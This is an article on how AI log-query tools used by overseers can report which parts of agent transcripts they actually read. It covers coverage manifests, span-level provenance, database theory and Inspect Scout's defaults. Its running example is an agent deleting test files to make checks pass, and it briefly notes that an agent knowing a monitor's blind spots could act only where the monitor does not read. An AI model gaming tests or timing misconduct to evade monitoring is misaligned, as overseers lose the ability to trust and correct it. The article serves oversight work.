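# Coverage manifests and span-level provenance: how AI log-query tools can report what they read

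## How a log-query tool works and where text drops out

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools such as a code editor or a web browser, receives their output and chooses its next step. The software around the agent keeps a log of this activity. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record generated by the use of an AI system, including the instructions and messages the model received, its replies and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the ordered messages and tool calls of one run. Evaluators read transcripts because a score doesn't show why an agent got the result it did. The agent may have failed because of a bug in the test environment, or it may have reported progress it never made. The UK AI Security Institute's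 *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists both among the problems that transcripts can reveal.

Hardly anyone reads these logs from end to end. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analyzed a single run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89% of them in the work of sub-agents, helpers given tasks by the main agent. At three words to four tokens and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 650 hours. The reader would also need the expertise to connect events far apart in the run. Dubois and colleagues advise people to read a sample instead, with some transcripts read in full and others only at the start and the end. Operators of ordinary software faced this volume problem earlier, and Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*,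 found 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to software logs.

Overseers, the people who judge what an AI system did, usually have a second language model read the system's logs. The software for this, called a log-query system, answers a question about logs by having a model read or search them. The overseer types a question and relies on the reply, which may be one word long. The software processes the log in several steps before it replies, and text can drop out at every step.

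### From the log to the answer

In this invented example, a company's agents have been working on its code. An overseer asks whether any agent deleted a test file, which contains code that checks whether the program works. Deleting one is an easy way to make a failing check disappear. The store holds 230 transcripts with 60 million tokens in total, and the tool returns "no".

Text first drops out before anyone runs a query, when the logging software fails to record it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 core studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, on how developers capture, restructure and analyse agent logs. Most of the logging systems it compares record from within the agent's own software, using wrappers or callbacks around each call. A few intercept traffic from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. Interception catches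 activity that the built-in recorder misses, but someone then has to work out which agent caused it. Wang and colleagues found that these systems commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and execution context, but record reasoning, permissions and the links between cooperating agents much less consistently. According to the survey, later processing cannot faithfully restore what the logging left out.

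Suppose an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes the test file. If the log keeps only the command that started the script, no transcript contains the deletion, and a tool that read all 60 million tokens perfectly would still answer "no". Whole runs can also be missing from the log. In its account of how it monitored its internal coding agents in March 2026, OpenAI put the traffic outside coverage at less than 0.1%, mainly from bespoke or local setups, according to SecurityBrief.

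Next the tool selects transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, who wanted to know how often models refused hacking exercises, removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing the remaining 1,247 transcripts. This is sensible when measuring ability, since a crashed run is not a fair attempt, but it is worse when looking for misconduct, because the agent's actions may have caused the crash. Transect, an open-source package for analysing long runs, also leaves out attempts by default. Unless the user specifies which attempts at a task to analyse, it takes the earliest one recorded as successful. Pilditch and colleagues note this themselves and tell users who need all attempts to set that option explicitly. In the invented example, a filter for completed runs removes 30 transcripts containing 6 million tokens.

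Logs are structured data, so the tool must convert the remaining records into text a model can read. The industrial tool in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) keeps only the timestamp and message from each log entry, which shrank the log context by about 80% and reduced cost. Whether the discarded fields matter depends on the question. In the example here, a field holding a file path would matter. Some records can't be converted. A new format needs its own parser or adapter, and if a provider has redacted a model's reasoning, the tool can include it only when the source supplies a readable summary. In the example, every selected transcript converts.

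The text then has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at one call. The tool may truncate the text, keeping part and dropping the rest. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), an evaluation of situation reports written by language models, describes software that keeps the first 20,000 characters of each source document and marks the cut. Transect has much tighter limits when it divides a run into phases. By default, its judge model gets at most 300 characters of a message, roughly fifty words, and another 300 of the recorded reasoning. The text of a sub-agent's task stops at 800 characters and the extracted task prompt at 2,400. The excerpts include tool names but not full tool arguments. This may be enough to label phases of work, but it would be a poor basis for finding one deletion command. For finer questions, users can write their own scanners. Pilditch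 and colleagues did this when they had a model classify each of the main agent's outputs from its full text and tool arguments.

A tool can instead cut a transcript into segments and read each in a separate call. It then reads all the text but may miss connections between segments. If an agent moves the test file to a temporary folder in one segment and empties the folder in the next, neither segment alone shows that the test was deleted. In the example, the tool reads long transcripts in segments and also caps the length of any single tool output. Fourteen transcripts contain outputs over the cap, and the tool reads only 3 million of the 10 million tokens in those transcripts.

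Losses during reading are harder to count. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnostic study of agents doing research, warns that a model given a single open-ended request to critique a transcript reliably focuses on whatever is most salient in the last few thousand tokens. A model's recall, the share of true instances in the supplied text that it reports, is therefore separate from how much text it received. A tool may also stop reading on purpose. Dubois and colleagues suggest returning a result at the first detection to save tokens, which works for "did any agent do this?" but not for "how many did?". Calls to the model can also fail. In the example, six calls fail, one for each of six transcripts, and 4 million tokens go unread.

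The model's reply must then pass through a parser, because the tool requires a fixed format. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses language models to list hazards in safety-critical designs. When a reply does not parse, for instance because it broke off halfway, the tool skips the item and the run still completes, so the model's finding is lost even though the model received the text. The paper's results table has a column for such items; without it, a run with gaps would look like any other finished run. Broken replies are not always rare. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* reports that in one trial with an output limit of 32,000 tokens, 25% of the calls that had to follow a fixed schema hit the limit, compared with 8% of generic calls. Raising the limit to 48,000 lowered the overall share to 1%.

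Last, the tool merges the replies. For a yes-or-no question, the natural rule is to answer "yes" if any reply is "yes", so a missing reply has the same effect as a "no". The answer therefore doesn't show that six calls in the example failed. Merging can also hide gaps in a visual display. Transect draws a continuous band of activity labels along a run's timeline, but it labels some turns by their position, without a model judging their content. The band doesn't show which turns these are, though a careful user can find them in Transect's data tables, which record the basis of each label.

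### The coverage manifest and span-level provenance

Accounting for these losses requires a unit to count, which can be a token, a turn, a tool call, a file or a transcript. Each unit in the store ends up in one of four states. The table applies these states to the invented example, using the transcript as the unit and also listing tokens.

| State | Meaning | Transcripts | Tokens in store (millions) | Tokens read (millions) |
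|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read whole | All of the unit's text went to the model | 180 | 40 | 40 |
| Truncated | A length limit let only part of it through | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Skipped, by the filter | The tool did not supply the unit | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Skipped, after a failed call | The tool did not supply the unit | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Unparseable | The tool could not turn the unit into usable text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
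| Total | | 230 | 60 | 43 |

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count content as "read" when it enters the agent's context through a tool call. The same convention works here for a model that answers questions about logs, but it doesn't establish whether the model took notice of the content.

A coverage manifest is a record, attached to an answer, of each unit's state and the reason for it. It shows how much of the log the model was given and which parts it lacked. Existing software already produces similar records. The corpus manifest in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* specifies the truncation rule and the excluded documents. Transect's reports end with a section on scan execution and coverage, which compares the number of completed transcripts with the recorded scope and lists errors. Pilditch and colleagues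 caution that a completed scan may still have produced no usable label. They also caution that their measure of how many units each judge model labelled is based on the records present, so it cannot detect a unit that is missing from them altogether. A manifest should therefore start from an inventory of the store, because one that starts from the list of results would omit the 30 transcripts that the filter removed. The inventory should also count text before conversion, or an entry that lost 80% of its content in conversion will be recorded as fully read.

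Span-level provenance links a statement in the answer to the exact passage that supports it, such as a line range in a particular tool output. Dubois and colleagues recommend making a model cite the relevant section, for example by line number, because models sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* has its judge model tie its claims to line numbers, file names or exact values, and uses an automated check to penalise documents that lack them.

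Neither record can replace the other. If the tool had answered "yes, in transcript 112", a link to the command would let the overseer check the claim in a minute, regardless of coverage. Such a link shows where a statement comes from, but Wang and colleagues stress that it does not establish that the processing in between was faithful or complete. A "no" answer has no passage to link to, so only the manifest bears on it. The manifest shows how much text the model was given but does not guarantee that the model read it well.

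### Why 78% and 72% describe the same run

The tool read 180 of 230 transcripts whole (78%) and 43 million of 60 million tokens (72%). The token percentage is lower because the transcripts that were truncated or had failed calls were long. The truncated ones average about 714,000 tokens and the ones with failed calls about 667,000, compared with about 222,000 for those read whole. Together, the 20 transcripts that were truncated or had failed calls make up 9% of the store by number and 23% by tokens. The 72% includes 3 million tokens read from the truncated transcripts; without them, it would be 67%.

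The lengths are invented, but real transcripts should show a difference in the same direction, since longer transcripts are more likely to hit a length limit. A count of transcripts will then tend to overstate how much of the text the tool read.

Other ways of counting make the tool's coverage look higher, so a percentage is close to useless without its unit and scope. Smyth and colleagues call a file "touched" once a single line unique to it has entered the agent's context. They measure the share of lines read separately, because an agent that saw only line 1 can't see a defect on line 20. By the "touched" standard, the tool covered 194 of 230 transcripts, or 84%. If it defines its scope after the filter has run, it can report that 194 of 200 scans completed, or 97%. But the overseer asked about *any* agent, so the scope is the whole store and the denominator should include the 30 filtered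 transcripts.

The reasons text went unread matter as much as the totals because they call for different fixes. Retrying six calls would probably recover 4 million of the 17 million unread tokens. Another 6 million require a decision about whether unfinished runs should count, and the remaining 7 million require a higher cap on tool outputs or a separate search through them. Until then, how reliable the "no" is depends on how likely a deletion was to be in the unread text, and we can't assume that crashed runs and very long outputs contain none.

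## What a negative answer shows when only part of the log was read

The tool's "no" would be false if a single command appeared anywhere in the example's 17 million unread tokens, but a correct "yes" would be true regardless of what those tokens contained.

### What partial reading does to each type of question

In database theory, a query is monotone if adding data can add results but never remove any. "Did any agent delete a test file?" is monotone. The table shows how partial reading affects several types of question, assuming the model reports nothing that isn't in the log.

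| Type of question | Example | What an answer from partial reading establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Did any agent delete a test file? | A "yes" stands. A "no" does not. |
| How many times? | How many test files did agents delete? | The count is a lower bound. |
| What is the average? | How long is the average transcript? | The figure can be too high or too low. |
| Was it always so? | Did agents always stay in their own folders? | One counterexample refutes the claim. Partial reading cannot confirm it. |
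| Which ones lack something? | Which agents changed code without running the tests? | The list can omit agents and can also include agents wrongly. |

A count is a lower bound only if the tool counts each deletion once, and a tool that reads overlapping segments may count the same deletion twice.

In the example store, leaving out transcripts can make the average length too high or too low. All 230 transcripts average 261,000 tokens. The filter removes 30 unfinished runs, which are fairly short, and the remaining 200 average 270,000. A tool that used only the 180 transcripts it read whole would get 222,000, because it would leave out the longest ones. An overseer who doesn't know what was left out can't tell whether the reported average is too high or too low.

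Sometimes the counterexample to an "always" claim is that something is missing from a transcript. Suppose the overseer asks whether every agent ran the tests before finishing, and the tool finds no test run in one transcript. That refutes the claim only if the tool read the whole transcript, since the agent may have run the tests in the part that the tool cut. The last row of the table has the same problem, because the tool may read the passage where an agent changes the code but not the passage where the agent runs the tests.

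Databases produce wrong entries of this kind when some of their data is unavailable. In *Partial results in database systems*, Lang, Nehme and colleagues (2014) proposed that a database should sometimes return a partial answer and explain its defects, rather than always try to avoid partial answers. In the patent application *Partial Result Classification*, Lang, Nehme and colleagues (2015) work through a query that averages values by group and keeps the groups whose average passes a test. When some data is missing, only group C is correct. Group A has the wrong average. Group B is missing from the result, perhaps because all its data was missing, and group E is missing because its average was wrong and failed the test. Group D appears although it isn't in the true result, an error the application calls a phantom. An overseer who asked which agents fail more than a third of their commands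 would risk all of these errors if the tool read only part of the log.

### The chance of missing one event

Suppose that the log contains exactly one deletion, that the evidence fits in one place, and that this place is equally likely to be any token in the store. The chance that the model received it is then the coverage in tokens, *c*. If the model did receive it, the model reports it with probability *r*, its recall. The tool therefore finds the deletion with probability *c·r* and misses it with probability

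1 − *c·r*.

In the example, *c* is 43/60, or 0.717. If recall *r* is 0.9, *c·r* is 0.645 and the chance of a miss is 0.355. That is the sum of 0.283, the chance that the deletion is in unread text, and 0.072, the chance that the model receives the deletion and overlooks it.

The overseer wants to know how likely it is that an agent deleted a test file, given that the tool returned "no". This also depends on how likely a deletion was beforehand. Suppose the overseer estimates that chance at 10%, based on experience with similar agents. Out of 1,000 stores like this one, 100 would then contain a deletion, and the tool would miss it in 35.5 of those on average. The other 900 would contain none, and if the tool raises no false alarms, it would return "no" for all of them. So 35.5 of the 935.5 negative answers would be wrong, or 3.8%. With full coverage, the tool would miss 10 deletions, and 10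 of the 910 negative answers would be wrong, or 1.1%. A "no" is therefore about three and a half times as likely to be wrong when the tool has read only part of the log.

The same answer should reassure an overseer less if they had stronger grounds for suspicion. If the chance was 50% before the "no", it is still 26% afterward, compared with 9% if the tool had read the whole log.

The result also depends on using the right coverage figure. Using the scan completion rate of 97%, which doesn't account for the filtered runs and truncated outputs, gives a remaining risk of 1.4%, almost as low as with full coverage. Successfully retrying the six failed calls would lower the risk only from 3.8% to 3.2%.

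Repeated behaviour is easier to catch. If there were three deletions at independent random places, the tool would miss all of them with probability 0.355³, or about 4.5%. Real deletions may not be independent, though. If one agent made all three in a single skipped transcript, the tool would miss them all. Evidence split between two places is harder to catch. If an agent moves the file in one passage and empties the folder in another, and the two passages fall independently, the model receives both with probability *c*², or 0.51, so the tool misses almost half of such deletions even if the model overlooks nothing.

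The same product gives a rough correction for counts. If a tool found 12 deletions and deletions were scattered at random through the log, the estimated true number would be about 12/0.645, or 19.

These calculations assume no false alarms. If the model sometimes raises them, a "yes" is less reliable. Suppose it wrongly reports a deletion in 5% of the queries where it finds no real one. With the 10% starting chance, only about 60% of the stores that get a "yes" would contain a deletion. A link to the passage helps because the overseer can open it and check.

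### When the unread text differs from the rest

Random placement is the most doubtful assumption in the formula. An agent has most reason to delete a test when the test keeps failing. Failing tests can print long error reports, which are the kind of output that exceeds a cap, and a struggling agent may take many more steps and leave a longer transcript. Statisticians say data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Here, text about a deletion may be more likely than other text to go unread.

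To allow for this, the overseer can replace *c* with the chance that the event lies in text the model received. Suppose a deletion is three times as likely, per token, in the 20 transcripts with truncated outputs or failed calls as elsewhere. Those transcripts hold 14 million tokens, which count triple, as 42 million, and the other 46 million bring the total weight to 88 million. The tool read 40 million tokens at normal weight and 3 million at triple weight, or 49 million in all. The chance that the model received the deletion is therefore 49/88, or 0.557. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, keeping recall at 0.9 and the starting chance at 10%.

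| Where the deletion is likely to be | Chance the model received it | Chance of a miss | Chance of a deletion after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly in text the tool read | 1 | 0.100 | 1.1% |
| Equally likely in any transcript, at any point in it | 0.801 | 0.279 | 3.0% |
| Equally likely at any token | 0.717 | 0.355 | 3.8% |
| Three times as likely per token in truncated or failed transcripts | 0.557 | 0.499 | 5.3% |
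| Ten times as likely per token in truncated or failed transcripts | 0.376 | 0.661 | 6.8% |
| Certainly in text the tool did not read | 0 | 1 | 10% |

The coverage manifest would be identical in every row, so 72% coverage is compatible with any remaining risk from 1.1% to 10%. At 10%, the overseer has learned nothing from the answer. An agent that knew the tool's limits could deliberately produce the 10% case by acting only where the tool wouldn't read.

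The difference can also help the overseer. The cap trims tool outputs but not tool calls, so a deletion command that the agent typed itself stays in the log. If the 7 million trimmed tokens could not contain the evidence, the relevant text would shrink to 53 million tokens and the risk would fall to 2.9%. But when an agent runs a clean-up script, the only trace of the deletion may be a line in the script's output.

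An overseer who has the manifest can test such guesses by reading a random sample of the unread units. Random selection removes the link between what a unit contains and whether it is read, at least within the sample. Retrying only the units that are short or take little compute to read would not remove that link.

### Why a "no" has no passage to cite

Research on the provenance of database results helps explain why a link can support a "yes" but not a "no". In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished why-provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from where-provenance, the locations from which the query extracted it.

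Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate the difference with a travel website that has a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query asks for the names and phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours is in the result because of its row in the agencies table and either of its two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Each pair of agency row and tour row is a witness, a set of records sufficient to put BayTours in the result. The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell in the agencies table.

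A link from an answer to a line in a log resembles where-provenance, but some findings need more than one location. For the two-step deletion, the witness is both passages. An overseer who followed a link to only one would see a command that looks harmless.

For a monotone query, a witness remains sufficient whatever else the database contains, so a "yes" based on a partial reading still holds. An empty result has no witness. Cheney and colleagues restrict their account to monotone queries and conclude that provenance for negation and aggregation needs further work. They also describe dependency provenance, which marks the parts of the input on which each part of the output depends. In the log example, a "no" depends on every unit the model read, because a deletion recorded in any of them could have changed the answer. The closest equivalent to a citation for a "no" is therefore the set of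 units read, including which parts of the truncated ones were read. The unread units have no effect on the tool's answer, but whether that answer is correct depends on them too.

*Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) introduces a method for finding out why a result the user expected is missing. The method follows the matching records through the query until it reaches the "picky" operation that dropped them. A developer who knew of a deletion in transcript 112 could trace it through a log-query tool in the same way, checking whether the filter removed the transcript, the cap cut the passage, the call failed or the parser rejected the reply. This would be a good way to find faults in the tool, and the developer could plant a deletion to test it. The method is less useful to an overseer with no particular deletion in mind, and it can't trace a record that the logging software never made.

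### When part of a database is complete

An ordinary database can give a negative answer because of the closed world assumption, which holds that the database represents every occurrence in the part of the world it models, so anything absent from it is false. Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, considered this assumption unrealistic for many whole databases but correct for some of their parts. Motro proposed storing statements about which parts are complete and comparing each query with them.

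One of Motro's examples is a database of music recordings that is known to be complete for the CBS label. A query for all CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony gets a complete answer, but a query for Beethoven recordings on any label gets an answer that is complete only for CBS. Formally, an answer is complete if the parts declared complete together contain everything the query asks for, and partially complete if they only overlap with it.

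Motro stored these declarations as extra rows in the tables and adapted the database's operations to process them along with the data, so running a query also produces a verdict on whether the answer is complete. To keep the method simple and fast, Motro limited the kinds of declaration it could handle. Checking more general declarations would have required automated theorem proving, which needs heavy computation and cannot settle every case.

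Completeness information is particularly useful when a query finds nothing. Motro points out that if the system can establish that the empty answer is complete, it can report authoritatively that no such data exist. An overseer can get part of this benefit by narrowing the question. The tool in the example read 180 transcripts in full, so coverage is 100% for the claim that none of those 180 contains a deletion, and only the model's recall remains in doubt. The negative answer is only partially complete for the store as a whole.

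Sometimes a gap doesn't affect the answer. *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (Levy, 1996) addresses when a database with missing data can still answer a particular query completely. If all the unread log text came from one team's agents, the gap would not affect the answer to a question about another team's agents.

Motro's guarantee is stronger than any a coverage manifest can offer, because it concerns whether the database matches the world. A language model may also miss entries that match a condition, whereas a database operation finds every matching row. Even with a perfect manifest, then, the overseer can only estimate how likely a negative answer is to be correct.

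### How detailed the record of a failure must be

The work on partial results deals with failures during a query, which makes it a closer match for log-query tools. Its main setting is a table a customer has spread across hundreds or thousands of separate cloud databases. Lang and colleagues point out in their patent application that even if each database is available 99.9% of the time, a query over 1,000 of them will probably find at least one unavailable. If failures are independent, the chance is 63%. A system that returned nothing whenever this happened would be nearly unusable.

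The researchers' system instead returns the available results with two labels. The first describes the number of rows. A result is complete, incomplete if rows may be missing, phantom if it may have extra ones, or indeterminate if both are possible. The second marks values as credible, or as non-credible if the system computed them from partial data. A total count over partial data is complete but non-credible, because the query returns one row, as it should, but the number in it may be wrong.

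How much of a result the system can label credible depends on how precisely it can identify the failure. If it can detect only that some source was unavailable, it must label the whole result indeterminate and non-credible. The patent application contrasts this with a query for revenue per supplier, where one machine holds half the suppliers and another holds the rest. If the system can identify which machine failed, it can label the totals for every supplier on the other machine complete and credible. This works because the query groups revenue by supplier and the data is also divided between the machines by supplier.

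If a log-query tool lists the transcripts for which calls failed, the overseer can keep the findings about all the others, whereas a report that only says "some calls failed" puts the entire answer in doubt. Suppose the overseer asks how many test files each agent deleted, and all the unread text belongs to two agents. The gaps don't affect the counts for the other agents. But if the overseer asks for counts by week, and those two agents worked every week, all the weekly counts are in doubt.

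The search method can also hide a failure. The patent application compares a query that scans every data source with one that uses an index to visit only the sources containing matches. If a source with no matches is down, only the scan encounters the failure, so the same answer can receive different labels. This is harmless in a database, because the index reliably identifies the sources that matter. A keyword search over logs is much less reliable, since an agent can delete a file without using the word "delete". A tool that searched this way could leave most of the store unopened and still finish without an error, which is another reason to start the manifest from an inventory.

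Lang, Nehme and Rae (2015), in *Database Optimization for the Cloud*, extended the idea to users who would accept a partial answer in return for a lower bill. They saw that if a user will accept missing rows, the cheapest strategy is to read nothing and return an empty result. Their system therefore lets users set a penalty for each kind of defect, which it weighs against the cost. Likewise, a log-query tool that always returned "no" without opening a transcript would never raise a false alarm, but its answer would leave the risk of a deletion at 10%.

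Lang and colleagues also suggest a way to choose between kinds of error. When a filter depends on values that may be wrong, the system can skip the filter and let every row through, so the user gets some extra rows but loses none wrongly. A log-query tool could similarly list transcripts with failed calls or broken replies as unresolved. The overseer would have six more transcripts to check, but the tool wouldn't silently count any of them as a "no".

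### Where the values of *c* and *r* must come from

The theory doesn't determine either number in the formula. The coverage of 0.717 comes from an invented store, and the recall of 0.9 is an assumption. Finding the coverage *c* for a real store requires comparing an inventory of the store with the text that the tool sent to the model. Estimating the recall *r* requires running the model on logs where the right answer is already known, and the result may differ for other questions or longer texts.

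Recall also determines how much further reading reduces the risk. If recall were 0.5 in the example, the risk after a "no" would be 6.7%, and reading the remaining 17 million tokens would lower it only to 5.3%. Raising recall to 0.9 without reading any more text would lower the risk to 3.8%.

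## Inspect Scout: how a scan divides, cites and counts what it reads

The coverage of a scan depends heavily on the tool's default settings. Meridian Labs documents the defaults of Inspect Scout, its open-source package, in unusual detail. Scout's users write scanners, which are functions that check a transcript for something and return a result. Scout reads logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, and from several other sources. According to the changelog (Meridian Labs, 2026), the first release, 0.4.0, came out in December 2025, and version 0.4.20 added automatic splitting of long transcripts on 16 March 2026. The package had reached version 0.4.31 by mid-May, and later releases may have changed some of the details below.

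### What reaches the scanning model

Suppose the overseer of the invented store writes a scanner that checks whether the agent deleted a test file. Scout runs it once for each selected transcript. The scanner has to declare which messages it needs, and Scout never calls a scanner that declares nothing. Meridian Labs' *Scanners* presents loading only the declared messages as a way to save time, since Scout never unpacks messages that no scanner will use. But a scanner that declares only the agent's own messages would receive the command that starts a clean-up script without the output that lists the deleted files.

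Scout then converts the loaded messages into text. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, it removes system messages by default, which typically hold the operator's standing instructions, and keeps recorded reasoning and tool use. Even a scanner that loads all messages therefore loses the system messages at this step. The loss matters a good deal if the overseer asks whether the agent broke a rule, because "never delete tests" may appear only in the system message, but it hardly matters if the question is whether a deletion happened.

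Compaction is a further problem in long runs. The agent's software replaces the earlier part of its context with a summary so that the agent can continue. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes the options for handling this. The default, "all", joins the messages from before and after each compaction, while "last" keeps only the messages from the agent's final model call. Suppose an agent deletes a test file in its first hour, and the summary describes that hour as tidying the test folder. Under "last", the scanning model would get the summary but not the delete command, and the transcript would still count as scanned.

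These options work on Scout's record of events, such as individual model calls. Most of Meridian Labs' examples load messages but no events, so Scout splits the stored message list as it is. Whether that list still contains messages from before a compaction would depend on the software that wrote the log.

Some logs arrange a run as a tree, with a branch for each sub-agent, and a depth setting limits how many levels Scout reads. A shallow limit could leave out most of a run like the one Pilditch and colleagues analysed, where sub-agents produced most of the text. Version 0.4.31 (6 May 2026) changed how Scout counts levels, so the same setting can cover different text in earlier and later versions. A coverage manifest would therefore need to include the software version as well as the setting.

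### From a numbered message to a stored reference

Scout numbers the messages it sends to the model and, in its standard prompt, instructs the model to explain its answer and cite messages by number. In Meridian Labs' worked example, the assistant declines to help a user hack into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the scanner checks whether the assistant refused. The scanning model replies that it did, cites [M2], and puts "yes" on the last line. Scout stores the value as true, keeps the explanation, and converts M2 into the permanent identifier of the assistant's message. An overseer can then open that message from the results viewer. The numbering continues from one segment of a transcript to the next, so M2 always refers to the same message.

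These references allow the kind of check that Dubois and colleagues recommend, but each one points to a whole message, which is coarser than span-level provenance. A message can be one command or a test report of several thousand lines, and finding the right line requires a manual search or one of the methods for citing exact passages. When Scout converts a reference to M2, it looks up the message but doesn't test whether the message supports the explanation. A "no" answer may also include references, but they only show which messages the model mentioned.

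### How Scout splits a transcript and merges the results

When a transcript is too long for the scanning model, Scout cuts it into segments that fit within 80% of the available context and scans each with the same question. With a 200,000-token window, a segment can hold about 160,000 tokens. In the invented store, the transcripts that the tool read whole average 222,000 tokens, so a typical one would need two calls. Those with over-long outputs average 714,000 and would need about five. Splitting avoids the kind of cap that left 7 million tokens unread in the invented tool's scan, but Meridian Labs doesn't specify what happens to a single message longer than a segment.

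A reducer then merges the segment results into one. "Any" returns true if any segment's result was true. "Majority" returns the most common value and breaks ties in favour of the last segment, while "last" keeps the last segment's value. Other reducers take an average, a maximum or a minimum, or combine lists. For free-text answers, a language model by default writes one answer from the segments' answers and explanations.

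For example, Scout would read a 400,000-token agent transcript in three segments, and the agent might have deleted a test file in the middle one.

| What the model reports for the three segments | "Any" | "Majority" | "Last" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, yes, no (it notices the deletion) | Yes | No | No |
| No, no, no (it overlooks the deletion) | No | No | No |

Only "any" suits this question, because the other two reducers would discard a correct finding. If the model overlooks the deletion, "any" returns false, as it would for a transcript with no deletion. The merged value doesn't show that it came from three readings, none of which included the whole run.

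"Any" also raises more false alarms in long transcripts. If the model wrongly reports a deletion in 5% of segments, and these errors are independent, 14% of three-segment transcripts will get at least one false "yes".

Some behaviour isn't fully visible in any one segment. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner with a category for partial refusal, where an agent shows some refusal but goes on to make meaningful progress. They decided not to chunk the transcript or stop at the first refusal, because a model can refuse at first and comply later. Scout now splits over-long transcripts anyway. If an agent refuses in the first of three segments and works normally in the other two, the labels might be "critical refusal", "no refusal" and "no refusal", and "majority" would return "no refusal". A language model merging the explanations might identify a partial refusal, but it would not have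 the original messages.

### When a segment or a reply fails

Meridian Labs doesn't specify what happens if one of the three calls fails. The sample code in *Scanner Tools*, which Meridian Labs describes as roughly the implementation of the standard scanner, suggests that the failure would end the scan of that transcript. The code scans the segments one at a time, collects the results in a list, and runs the reducer at the end, but nothing in the loop catches errors. If the second segment failed, the reducer would not run, and Scout would record an error instead of a result. This is safer than treating the missing segment as a "no", but it would also discard a "yes" from the first segment.

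Users can also write scanners that skip a failed segment and merge the rest. Merging with "any" would then count the missing reply as a "no".

Replies that the software cannot parse are another source of false negatives. Since version 0.4.20, Scout's standard function has asked the model to try again, with feedback on the format. The sample custom scanner in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is cruder and records false unless the reply begins with the word "yes". It would record a bolded "Yes" as false because the reply would begin with asterisks. It would also record "I cannot assess this" as false, and Dubois and colleagues report that scanning models do sometimes refuse in those terms. The code keeps the full reply as the explanation, so users can recover from these mistakes, but only by reading the explanations of negative results.

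When a provider's content filter blocks a request, Scout retries it three times by default, and the results table has a separate error type for refusals. The label is useful because these failures are unlikely to be random. A filter is more likely to block a transcript about hacking than one about formatting a spreadsheet, and the hacking transcript may be the one the overseer most wants read. Since version 0.4.19, Scout has also stored the model's stop reason, which can distinguish a finished reply from one that hit an output limit.

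Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, ran into several of these problems with a Scout scanner that looks for answers that don't follow from the model's stated reasoning. Santano dropped one candidate for the scanning model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, because it failed so often to produce valid structured output. The model Santano chose, Claude Opus 4.6, had an overall recall of 0.71 on a benchmark of 60 labelled transcripts. That recall would raise the risk after a "no" in the invented example from 3.8% to 5.2%, though a file deletion is probably easier to recognise than a gap in reasoning. Santano also had to leave out GPT-5.4, one of the models under study, because its transcripts contained no reasoning under the default settings.

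Some text is lost before Scout receives it. Inspect, the framework that writes many of these logs, used to read truncated log files as empty. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix on 28 October 2026 that makes Inspect raise an error instead. Before the fix, a scanner could have received an empty transcript and correctly found nothing in it. The same release stopped agent commands from bypassing transcript recording.

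### What "complete" means

By default, an error in one transcript doesn't stop a scan. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, Scout reports the error and continues, but doesn't yet mark the scan complete. The user can then resume the scan, which retries the failures, or run the "complete" command, which finishes the scan without retrying them, according to Meridian Labs' *scout scan*. A separate option aborts the scan at the first error.

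Meridian Labs does not state the completion flag's value after someone uses the "complete" command. Meridian Labs' *Scanning* defines a complete job as one with "all transcripts scanned", but describes the command as completing a scan despite errors in some transcripts. The command therefore probably sets the flag to true. If so, a true flag can mean either that Scout scanned every selected transcript or that a user accepted the failures. In the invented example, the scan could be marked complete with six transcripts and 4 million tokens unread. An older guide, Meridian Labs' *Results*, advises users to check the flag before they read the results, and this scan would pass that check.

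The failures would still be on record. The results table has columns for each transcript's error and its type, and the scan's status includes a list of errors, but that list covers only the last attempt. If six transcripts failed and a retry recovered four, the list would show the other two. Meridian Labs changed this behaviour twice within a week in March 2026. Version 0.4.22 kept the old error file when a user resumed a scan, and version 0.4.23 went back to clearing it because errors that no longer applied were staying on the list.

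Automated pipelines often check a program's exit code instead of its error list. Until version 0.4.29 (May 2026), a scan that stopped early under the abort option could return the exit code for success.

### Choosing transcripts and checking the negatives

Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs among the normal steps of preparing a database, but add that the choice between excluding affected logs, filling in missing values and using incomplete data depends on the goals of the analysis. In their example, they filtered out incomplete runs while building a dedicated database for the project. Meridian Labs also recommends a dedicated database, so that the data stay the same throughout the analysis.

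This is good practice for reproducing a result, but it can hide how many transcripts there were before filtering. Scout saves the filter conditions of a scan, but not a filter that the user applied earlier, while copying transcripts into the new database. If the overseer in the example had built the database that way, the scan's record would show 200 transcripts in the source and 200 selected, with no sign of the 30 unfinished runs.

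Dubois and colleagues advise chunking long transcripts because scanning models often struggle with long outputs, for instance when counting. They list how quickly reliability falls with transcript length as an open question. Scout's segments don't fully address this, since Scout splits a transcript only when the text exceeds the window. A user who suspects that the model is missing things in long inputs can set a smaller window to get shorter segments, but this creates more boundaries that evidence can fall across.

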